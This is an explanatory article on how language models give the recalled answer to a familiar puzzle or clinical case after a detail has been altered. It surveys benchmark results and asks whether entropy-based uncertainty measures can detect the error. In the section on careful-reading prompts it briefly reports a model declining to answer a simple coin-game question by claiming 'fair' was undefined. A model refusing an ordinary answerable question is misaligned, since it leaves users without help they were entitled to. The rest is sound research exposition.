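# Detecting when a language model answers a familiar problem instead of the one it was given

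## Familiar answers, altered problems and model uncertainty

Large language models learn from text in which some puzzles, textbook exercises and clinical cases appear many times, usually with their answers. If someone changes a detail in one of these problems so that the usual answer no longer fits, the model sometimes gives that answer anyway. The reply can read as smoothly as a correct one, so a user who does not already know the right answer has little way to tell that it is wrong. Several methods try to detect errors from the model's own uncertainty, measured by how widely its probabilities spread, whether repeated attempts agree, or the confidence level given in its reply. Whether they work on this particular error is an open question.

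In an old riddle, a cowboy rides in on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. This is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs this riddle with a version in which the cowboy leaves on Monday. The altered version involves no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that explains it by saying the horse is named Friday has answered the original riddle instead of the one it was given.

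The original riddle is a *familiar problem*, one that appears with its answer many times in training text. The Monday version is an *altered problem*, a familiar problem with a detail changed so that the original answer is wrong. For the Monday version, "Friday is the horse" is the *recalled answer*, and giving it is an error called *substitution*.

In this example, the recalled answer is unnecessary rather than impossible, because a horse named Friday could carry its rider out of town on a Monday. When Fascendini and colleagues gave models a nearly identical pair of problems (the rider arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday), the more lenient of their two answer keys accepted the horse. A strict grader marks that answer wrong because nothing in the question requires a named horse. Altered problems make clearer tests when the old answer contradicts the new facts.

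### What substitution is not

Errors caused by ignorance are the ones most easily confused with substitution. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses *confabulation* to mean answering without the knowledge to support an answer, which shows up as arbitrary or contradictory answers across repeated attempts. The cowboy case is different. If the same model is asked only which day falls three days after Friday, it will very likely answer Monday, which would show that it had the knowledge it needed in the cowboy case and did not use it.

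A calculation slip is also different from a substitution. A model that takes the Monday version at face value, counts forward from Friday and lands on Tuesday has answered the problem it was given, but incorrectly. An odd reply can also come from ambiguity in the problem. "Stays for three days" is slightly ambiguous, and someone who counts Friday as the first day has the cowboy leaving on Sunday and might fairly object that Monday is a day late. That objection is based on the wording of the altered problem, and a clarifying question would settle it. An answer about the horse is irrelevant whichever way the days are counted.

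Verbatim copying of training text is also a separate matter, though probably a related one. A model may be able to recite the cowboy riddle word for word and still answer the Monday version correctly. It may also give the recalled answer in a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data, which a search for copied passages would miss. A similar error is to invent a new trick for the Monday version, such as a town that straddles the date line. That reply shows a habit of treating anything that looks like a riddle as one, but it is not the recalled answer.

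These distinctions matter for detection because the errors may produce different patterns when a model attempts the same problem several times. If the model doesn't know how to solve the problem, its answers should vary widely. If it makes a slip, the error should appear in some attempts but not others. If it substitutes a familiar problem, it might give the same wrong answer every time, or it might alternate between the familiar problem's answer and the right one. Much of the disagreement about uncertainty is over which of these two happens more often.

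### The idea in psychology

Psychologists have described something similar in people. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C. The practice problems could all be solved by the same roundabout method of filling B, then pouring off A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, this gives 100. People who had practised the method kept using it on later problems that a single subtraction would have solved. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, German for a mental set or attitude.

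The closest match to an altered problem is what Luchins called the extinction problem, on which the practised method fails. *Mind the Trap*, an experiment on mindfulness and mental rigidity, lists one in which jars A, B and C hold 14, 39 and 8 units and the target is 6. The practised method gives 9, while A − C gives 6. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) varied the amount of practice among 81 undergraduates. The extinction problem was solved by 95% of those with no practice problems, 100% of those with ten, 75% of those with 20 and 43% of those with 40. The groups were small and the trend only just reached statistical significance, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. Over the same range, the time students took on their last practice problem fell from about 32 seconds to 18. Students who had practised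 more were faster with the method but worse at dropping it, which is a reason not to treat fluency as a sign of correctness.

The failure is easier to see in some cases than in others. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) describes how many practised people declare the changed problem unsolvable, while newcomers solve it quickly. That declaration is at least a visible signal. The paper's other example is less encouraging. Expert chess players who had found a familiar checkmate reported that they were looking for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar solution, so their reports were a poor guide to where their attention went.

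A second line of work concerns the question rather than the method. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that many errors of judgment arise through *attribute substitution*, in which a person who has to assess one thing instead assesses a related thing that comes to mind more readily. Kahneman (2018), in the text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, gives the example of someone asked to estimate what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year, who in effect reports how easily examples of quick breakups come to mind. Such people, he writes, "offer a reasonable answer to a question that they have not been asked". They understand the question but don't notice that they are answering another. When they do notice, they revise the answer or drop it. Lack of knowledge is not the usual explanation either. In *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first printed in 2002, Kahneman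 and Frederick (2012) recall a survey of mathematical psychologists who put too much trust in small samples, although most of them could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation.

The experiments behind the idea also show how to detect substitution without measuring confidence. In one, Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave psychology students a character sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., and a list of nine fields of study. One group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. The sketch was unreliable and made Tom resemble students in the less populated fields, so the two rankings should have been negatively correlated, but their correlation was 0.97. The researchers inferred that the second group had answered the first group's question. A tester can make the same comparison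 with the cowboy riddle by giving a model both versions and checking whether its answer changes when the day does.

The parallel with people has limits. In Kahneman's account, people replace a hard question with an easier one, whereas the Monday version is *easier* than the riddle it imitates. The two cases share accessibility, which is how readily an answer comes up. Whether a person notices a substitution is also not direct evidence of the probabilities inside a language model. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) brought the Einstellung effect into language-model research with 618 word-grouping puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 did significantly worse on them than expert human players. Those puzzles include misleading clues in the question itself, so they test distraction and only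 indirectly test whether a model defaults to a well-known answer.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the reply so far. Ordinarily, the software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because of this *sampling*, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The *recall rate* is the share of replies, over repeated runs on one altered problem, that give the recalled answer.

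A setting called *temperature* controls how random the sampling is. It raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the model has only two possible continuations, one leading to the horse with probability 0.8 and one to the calendar with probability 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, 0.5 raises the horse's to about 0.94, and 2 lowers it to about 0.67. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated samples agree almost perfectly, however evenly the probabilities are spread. Agreement among samples therefore depends partly on the settings, and figures from studies that used different temperatures cannot be compared directly.

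Many current models also write out their working before the final answer. This *reasoning trace* is made of ordinary tokens, and each later token depends on it. A trace on the Monday version might begin by counting days, or by remarking that this is a classic riddle about a horse. If it begins with the riddle, the model is almost certain to answer with the horse by the time it reaches the final answer. Any uncertainty may have come several hundred tokens earlier, and a measurement taken only at the final answer would miss it.

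### Entropy, confidence and abstention

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two equally likely outcomes it is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. It falls to about 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and to zero when one outcome is certain. *Token entropy* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, often averaged over the whole response.

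A weakness of token entropy is that it rises whenever there are several ways to phrase the same answer. "Friday is his horse" and "The horse's name is Friday" mean the same thing but differ at the first word. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced *semantic entropy*, a detector of false output that avoids this problem by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same and taking the entropy over the groups. Suppose that ten samples on the Monday version split into seven for the horse and three for the calendar. The recall rate is 0.7 and the semantic entropy is about 0.88 bits, which is high. If all ten are for the horse, the recall rate is 1 but the semantic entropy is zero, the same as for ten correct answers, because entropy measures only how much the samples disagree.

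A related measure, *perturbation consistency*, is the share of pairs of answers that agree when the same problem is reworded or reformatted instead of repeated unchanged. It can also be high when the model consistently makes the same mistake.

*Confidence* is any score meant to express how likely an answer is to be right. It can come from token probabilities, from agreement among samples or from the model's own statement. For example, one prompt in *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) has the model give its best guess and then the probability that the guess is correct. A score is *calibrated* if it matches the rate of success, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is measured over a set of questions, so a model can appear well calibrated overall while being badly overconfident on a rare kind of question. Suppose a model is 95% confident on 990 ordinary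 questions and gets 95% of them right, but is equally confident on ten altered problems and gets them all wrong. Its overall accuracy is still about 94%, so its 95% confidence looks very well calibrated.

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise *abstains*, or declines to answer. Its *coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and its *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. If it answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets four of them wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers risk only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores than correct ones. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* presents semantic entropy as a ready-made safety gate of this kind for clinical work.

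*AUROC* is the usual measure of how well a score separates errors from correct answers. It is the chance that the score ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank errors as less suspect than correct answers. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a score can separate errors well on two sets of questions and still need a different threshold for each.

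### Three positions

A model's uncertainty might reveal that it has answered a familiar problem instead of the one it was given, because the recalled answer conflicts with the new facts and that conflict should show in the model's probabilities or samples. Semantic entropy is the best-developed tool for this approach, but Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect answers that are "arbitrary and incorrect". A recalled answer is incorrect but not arbitrary, so semantic entropy may miss it.

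The opposing view is that a model is confident when it recalls an answer, so its uncertainty is lowest where a warning is most needed. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes the general point that a continuation can have low entropy and still be invalid, though it deals with explanations rather than altered puzzles.

The remaining position is to check which question the model answered. *Answering the Wrong Question* has a model reconstruct the question from the reasoning trace alone, then compares the reconstruction with the original. If the original is the Monday version but the reconstructed question has the cowboy leaving on Friday, something has gone wrong, even if the model's confidence in its answer was high.

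The positions differ on whether the conflict between the old answer and the new facts leaves a detectable trace. It might show in the tokens of the reasoning, in how much the samples vary, or only in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. If the Monday in the question barely influences the computation, there may be no trace to detect.

They also disagree about whether a threshold carries over to altered problems. Developers normally set the threshold on ordinary questions, where low confidence mostly reflects missing knowledge. A threshold that keeps selective risk at 5% on those questions could let through most recalled answers on altered ones. An optimist can reply that the score is sound and only the threshold needs resetting, but that works only if developers have altered problems to reset it on and recalled answers already tend to get lower confidence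 scores than correct ones.

After a warning, a system can abstain or have the model read the question again. Abstention suits questions that the model cannot answer. The Monday version is easy, and the model could almost certainly answer it if it took the question as written, so a second reading may serve the user better. In a clinical case, where a second reading could repeat the first mistake, it may still be safer to abstain and refer the user to a doctor.

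## How often models give the familiar answer

Scores on altered problems range from 13% for a small model on one test to 86% for a strong model on another. They vary partly because the models differ and partly because researchers chose, worded and marked the problems differently. A model can also fail an altered problem without giving the recalled answer, so the error rate doesn't show how often models recall. Only some of the tests count recalled answers separately from other errors.

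### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. The answer to one original riddle is fire, which lives when you feed it and dies when you give it water. The altered version describes something that thrives when you give it water, which rules out fire and suggests a plant or some other living thing.

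Nine models answered all 60 riddles ten times each at temperature 1. Each time, they had to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the replies, and its marks mostly matched those of a person who independently marked 240 of them. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, and all nine did worse on the altered ones.

The drop varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the original riddles but only 35% of the altered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96% to 86%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus, solved fewer of the originals (75%) but more of the altered riddles (57%). Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before replying. However, they explicitly turned that mode off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models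 on default settings, so the claim is correct only if thinking was off by default in those models.

Unlike the models, people did better on the altered riddles. A hundred adults, each given six riddles, solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. This shows that the altered riddles make sense to people who don't already know the originals. It is weaker evidence about whether people resist recall, because the researchers dropped the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, and most participants had no stored answer to give. The water-jar experiments suggest that they would have done worse with practice.

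Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the original riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words, asked it to continue word for word, and scored the overlap with the real text from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 13 of the 30 riddles almost exactly. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in overlap multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the altered version by 0.76. A model that would otherwise solve a riddle half the time would then solve the original about 59% of the time and the altered version about 43% of the time.

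This is only a correlation, but general difficulty cannot easily explain it, since an easy riddle should raise both scores. Memorisation is also not the only factor. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the same number of riddles, but their scores on the altered versions were 51 points apart, so a model can evidently memorise a riddle and still answer the altered version correctly.

### How many of the errors are recalled answers

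Of the nine models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% used what Fascendini and colleagues call inventive reasoning, meaning wordplay, a double meaning or some other trick. This is only a rough measure of how many wrong answers were recalled from the original riddles. It includes tricks that a model made up on the spot, and it leaves out some recalled answers, because the researchers class the answers to five of the 30 originals as literal. For example, one original describes something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't one, and the answer is a kitten. If the altered riddle calls the animal a cat and a model still says "kitten", it has given the recalled answer, but a marker could reasonably code it as literal.

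In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) counted recalled solutions more directly. They made "unpuzzles" by editing 97 well-known puzzles as little as possible to make the answers obvious. In one original puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every door, the second closes every second door, the third changes every third door, and so on, which leaves ten doors open. In the unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past, so 50 doors stay open, but a Gemini model answered ten to both.

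Four annotators marked the answers of ten models by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 79% of the puzzles correctly but only 18% of the unpuzzles. The scores were 87% and 60% for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and 88% and 74% for its successor, o3.

For eight of the ten models, the annotators also looked for material carried over from the original puzzle. Those models gave roughly 480 wrong answers. About 45% of these had a solution nearly identical to the original's, another 37% borrowed something else from it, such as an assumption or a step, and the remaining 18% showed no trace of it. Some of the 37% may have reached the original's conclusion by different reasoning, so the 45% figure probably undercounts recalled answers. The share of errors with a nearly identical solution also varied by model, from 28% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

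One of the unpuzzles alters the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman devised to show that people often judge two claims together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the original, people read about a politically active woman and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The correct answer is bank teller. In the unpuzzle, the description includes the fact that she is active in the movement, and the choice is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 named the classic problem and explained its logic correctly, but wrongly chose bank teller.

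A correct answer can also show signs of recall. Another original problem asks whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all end up the same colour, if any two of different colours both change to the third colour when they meet. They can't, and the usual proof relies on a quantity that never changes. With 15 purple and 15 yellow they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. o1 correctly said yes, but it reworked the original proof and never found this pairing. A check on its reasoning might flag the answer even though the conclusion is right.

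Other tests show high error rates but don't measure how many of the errors are substitutions. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 annotators collect simple puzzles and exercises in Chinese and change one condition in each. The resulting benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems. Twenty-three models answered each problem five times at temperature 0.7, and their scores were on average 52 points lower on the changed problems than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, dropped from 86% to 23%, and o1 from 86% to 30%.

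In one pair, a boat that does 15 km/h in still water travels downstream for eight hours on a 3 km/h current, and the question is how long the return takes. The answer is 12 hours. In the altered version the boat *drifts* downstream, so it covers only 24 km and can return in two hours. o1 still answered 12, which is a clear substitution, but the benchmark marks answers only as right or wrong, so it would score an arithmetic slip the same way.

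RoR-Bench also has 32 altered text problems with no solution, and no model scored above 15% on them. In one pair, the task is to work out when two cars will meet. They drive towards each other in the original and apart in the altered version. A model that gives a time for the altered version may be answering the original from memory, or it may tend to give an answer whether or not one exists. That tendency would cause the same error on an unfamiliar exercise.

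For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Eleven models did nearly perfectly on the originals, but the best, o3, solved only 60% of the variants. GPT-4o solved 30%, and five smaller open models solved between 22% and 50%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that recalled solutions and overelaborate reasoning dominate the errors. However, their detailed classification sorts reasoning steps by logical fault, such as an unsupported assumption or an error carried forward from an earlier step. A recalled solution could fall under several of these headings, so the classification does not give a recall rate.

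### Clinical cases

The closest thing to a recall rate in medicine comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*. They built 5,383 pairs of clinical cases covering 49 diseases. They took cases from an existing dataset in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable and rewrote each as a first-person patient account. They then replaced the findings that favoured the correct diagnosis with findings that favoured its competitor, and left the rest unchanged. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid.

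Chen and colleagues' main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, is how often a model that diagnoses an original case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the altered case. Other wrong diagnoses of the altered case don't count towards it. Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems and report that leading models had high trap rates despite high accuracy on the original cases. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the model ignored the changed findings. In the rest, it noticed them but analysed them too little or explained them away.

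Unlike altered riddles, these cases start from a typical presentation of a disease rather than a famous case with a published answer. Most of the altered account still fits the old diagnosis, so a model that repeats it may be weighing the evidence badly rather than recalling an answer. A doctor could make the same mistake without having seen the case before. This ambiguity limits what the trap rate can show about memory.

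### The same problem in different words

An altered problem differs from the original in both its facts and its correct answer. A model might fail the altered version because it recalls the original, or because it can't do what the altered version requires. Malek and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting 64 of their unpuzzles with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. In one, the chameleons became fans of Spurs, Arsenal and Chelsea who switch to the third club whenever two rivals meet. This comparison isolates the effect of the wording better than any other among these tests. If a model fails the chameleon version but solves the football version, it had the ability it needed, and the familiar wording is the most likely reason for the failure.

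All nine models did better on the reworded problems. The table gives the percentage of the 64 problems that each model solved, according to Malek and colleagues.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
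| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

The gains range from 5 points for o3, which is about three problems, to 19 for GPT-4o. All nine models showed gains, which is more persuasive than any single result, but they answered the same 64 problems, so their results are not independent.

How Malek and colleagues selected the problems probably inflates the gains. Their instructions for writing an unpuzzle were to keep editing it until large models gave the original solution or answer, which favours unpuzzles that models fail. They also kept a reworded version only if the model that had rewritten it could solve it, which favours rewordings that models solve. Still, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by 19 and 8 points, although they did none of the rewriting. The solvability rule could have helped them only indirectly,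 by removing rewordings that are hard for models in general.

Even after rewording, the models missed between 20% and 52% of the problems, all of which have answers that should be obvious. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes. Others may still come from recall, since the football fans who switch clubs in the reworded version follow the same rule as the chameleons in the original.

### Whether the altered problems are fair

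Some apparent errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous altered problem. Fascendini and colleagues found that some of their own riddles still had a valid inventive answer after the change, such as the horse in the cowboy riddle. They had planned to use only a strict answer key, but they added the lenient one, which accepts any listed answer that logically works, and marked everything with both.

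Ambiguity explains a small part of the models' difficulty with the altered riddles. Most of the gap remains under the lenient key, which produced the averages of 84.9% and 50.7%. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were about 11 times as high on the originals as on the altered riddles under the lenient key, and about 14 times as high under the strict one. The lenient key also favours the models, because it credits a few recalled answers that happen to remain possible. People scored 77.4% on the altered riddles under the strict key and 80.5% under the lenient one, so they usually found the intended reading.

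The objection is stronger against some variants in *PHANTOM RECALL*. In a familiar puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none of them collide. One model's answer explicitly treated this as picking a direction at random, and a person might well assume the wording was a slip too. In another variant, the question is whether a frozen river or a bald dog better explains how a dog crossed a river without getting its fur wet. The expected answer is the bald dog, although Mukhopadhyay and colleagues concede that the frozen river is also plausible.

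Yan and colleagues tested whether models treat the altered detail as a typo. They added a sentence saying that the problem was correct and should be taken literally. Scores on the altered problems rose by only about five points on average, so typo correction explains little of the gap. They had a similar difficulty when using GPT-4o to mark the answers. Unless they firmly told it not to question the answer key, it disputed the altered problem instead of marking the reply.

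These rates may not apply outside the tests. Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models already solved, and Malek and colleagues kept edits that models failed. Both choices help expose the error, but they also make the scores overstate how often a user who changes a detail at random would get the recalled answer. Fascendini and colleagues describe no such filter, so their 50.7% is probably a better estimate, though only for riddles. None of these figures measures how often altered problems come up in ordinary use.

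### Longer reasoning and newer models

A reasoning trace gives a model more chances to pick up the changed detail, but also more chances to return to the familiar problem. The fairest comparison uses the same model with thinking switched on and off, and Yan and colleagues tested two models this way. In both, thinking improved scores on the original problems but barely changed them on the altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 77% to 80% on the originals and fell from 27% to 25% on the altered problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight points on the originals and two on the altered problems.

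In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined models' reasoning traces. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 84 altered competition mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles based on ten familiar ones. For the mathematics problems, they used a language model to generate five new conditions for each of 220 originals, giving 1,100 variants. A stronger model and then a human reviewer removed variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, leaving 84.

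The *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs in a reasoning trace that are closer to the solution of the original problem than to that of the altered one. Closeness is measured with text embeddings, which represent passages as lists of numbers. Accuracy changed little while the ratio stayed below about 40%, but fell steeply above that. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, contamination grew as the reasoning went on. Because the ratio measures resemblance, it can show that a trace has drifted towards the familiar solution, but not that the final answer is the recalled one.

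Jang and colleagues also tried to exclude cases in which the model misread the problem. They used a judge model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each trace reflected the stated conditions, then calculated accuracy only on the traces that did. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49%, against 59% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which the researchers treat as its base model. On problems from a second collection, MATH500, the scores were 48% and 56%. The margins of error overlap, so the evidence that reasoning training lowers accuracy is suggestive at best. One puzzle in the set describes a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number should never grow. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and returned to the familiar Fibonacci sequence.

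Other results favour reasoning models. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. But o3 is a different and newer model, so thinking may not explain the gap. In the unpuzzle test, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 53% of the set of 64, while its experimental thinking version solved 36%.

Newer models have generally done better on the unpuzzles. OpenAI's scores on the full set of 97 rose from 20% for GPT-4o to 60% for o1 and 74% for o3, and Google's rose from 18% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Progress on the altered riddles was less even across model families as of early 2026. Gemini's score rose from 47% for 2.5 Pro to 86% for 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 scored 43%, slightly below the older GPT-4.1 at 46%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models tested, had the lowest score. These tests don't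 include models released since mid-2026.

### Prompts that ask for a careful reading

If a model is able to solve an altered problem, a better prompt might be enough to make it do so. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a prompt that instructs the model to read the problem twice, list the information given, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question. The prompt also forbids memorised solutions and unstated assumptions, and allows the model to say that information is missing. The five open models gained between 5 and 10 points with this prompt. Qwen 2.5, the best of them, rose from 50% to 56%, so it still failed almost half the variants.

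Yan and colleagues tried the guarantee of correctness, worked examples, and both together. The figures for worked examples are averages over nine leading models:

- The original problem and its solution, shown as an example, added 5 points on the altered problems.
- The same example with the guarantee added 13 points.
- One altered problem from elsewhere in the set, with its solution, added 4 points.
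- Five such problems added 10 points.

o1 had the best result. Its score on the altered problems rose from 30% to 49% when it was given the original as an example and the guarantee, but it had scored 86% on the originals. A model can miss the difference even when it is shown the original. In one familiar puzzle, four people must cross a river with a single swimming ring that at most two can share, so someone has to keep bringing it back. The altered version says that three of the four can swim without the ring. Two of the swimmers can then cross without it while the other two people share it, and nobody has to return. o1 was shown the original puzzle and its solution first, but its answer still had someone bring the ring back.

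On the problems with no solution, the guarantee and a single example of another unsolvable problem had a larger effect, adding 27 points on average. GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 3% to 11%. The example may work by showing the model that "no solution" is an acceptable answer, rather than by getting it to read the changed detail.

Careful-reading prompts can also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. The guarantee lowered scores on the originals by about three points on average, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score fell from 82% to 44%. When asked whether a simple coin game was fair, it replied that the problem had not defined "fair" and gave no answer. A developer who adds such a prompt to every question would lose correct answers to ordinary problems to recover a few on altered ones. Using the prompt only on suspicious questions would avoid most of that loss, but it requires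 a way to identify them.

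## The case that uncertainty reveals the substitution

The easiest way to identify suspicious questions is to look at the model's uncertainty. In the altered cowboy riddle, the familiar wording makes the answer about the horse more likely, while "Monday" makes the answer about the calendar more likely. If both effects are strong, the two answers divide the probability between them. The model should then look less certain than it does on an ordinary question, where everything in the prompt favours the same answer.

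Earlier tests give this some support. Rewording the unpuzzles helped the models that Malek and colleagues tested, so a model that gives the recalled answer can often produce the right one too. In many of its errors on Chen and colleagues' clinical cases, GPT-5 detected the changed findings, and on another run it might have based its diagnosis on them.

### One token at a time

The most direct place to look for two competing answers is in the next-token probabilities. If p(v) is the probability of token v at step t, the entropy of that step is

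H(t) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Mean token entropy is the average of H(t) over all the tokens in the response. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a model writes 200 tokens in reply to the Monday version and is undecided at only one of them, where it is equally likely to start explaining the horse or counting the days. That token has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the other 199 are near zero, the mean for the whole response is about 0.003 nats. If a model instead gives every token a probability of 99.9% and leaves the remaining 0.1% to one alternative, the mean is 0.008 nats. A response with no real decision in it can therefore have a higher mean entropy than one in which the model was evenly split between two answers.

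Adding up the entropies instead of averaging them doesn't help much. The uncertain token contributes 0.69 nats to the total, but the other 199 tokens, at 0.008 each, contribute about 1.6. Taking the highest value would find the uncertain token, but it would also find every place where the model's probability was split between two ways of saying the same thing.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses two simpler measures alongside token entropy. *Least confidence* is one minus the average probability of the most likely token, and *margin uncertainty* is one minus the average gap between the two most likely tokens. At the undecided token, the top probability is only 0.5 and the gap is zero, a strong signal on both measures. But both are averaged over the response, so the 199 confident tokens dilute that signal in the same way.

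Another option is to compute the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities:

P(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Longer answers have lower probabilities because they have more factors, so researchers often divide the logarithm of P(s) by the number of tokens, but this brings back the dilution. Looking only at the final answer after a reasoning trace doesn't help, because by then the model has usually settled on the horse or the calendar.

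### Several answers to one question

Sampling avoids the dilution, because it doesn't matter where in the response the model was undecided. If one token at even odds sends the reply towards the horse or the calendar, about half the replies should end with each. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, first proposed semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues later developed further. It takes three steps:

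1. Sample several replies to the same prompt.
2. Group the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A language model that can judge entailment compares each new reply with one member of every existing group, and the reply starts a new group if it matches none of them.
3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group to get P(c), the probability of that meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

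Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping answers by meaning with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats and grouping changes nothing. If the answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, the first two merge and the entropy drops to 0.33.

Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. For those models, Farquhar and colleagues replace P(c) with the share of samples in each group, and they found that this *discrete* version worked about as well. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, simplify the method further for questions with short answers. A program extracts the final answer from each of k samples, such as a number or the letter of an option, and treats 26 and 26.00 as the same. With p(a) as the share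 of samples that end in answer a, their *answer instability* is

U = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

When the possible answers are letters or numbers, this is discrete semantic entropy without the entailment step.

The grouping step can go wrong. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model classified equivalence correctly about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on the other. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when a television service launched, and the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so it reported uncertainty where there was almost none. Altered problems may add another risk, because the entailment model also receives the question and may treat it as mistaken, as GPT-4o did when it marked answers for Yan and colleagues.

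Applied to the Monday version of the cowboy riddle, with ten samples, the discrete version gives these values:

| Replies giving the horse | Replies giving the calendar | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The amount of disagreement among sampled answers is the same whichever answer is in the majority, so sampling can detect a recall rate near one half but can't distinguish a rate of 0 from a rate of 1.

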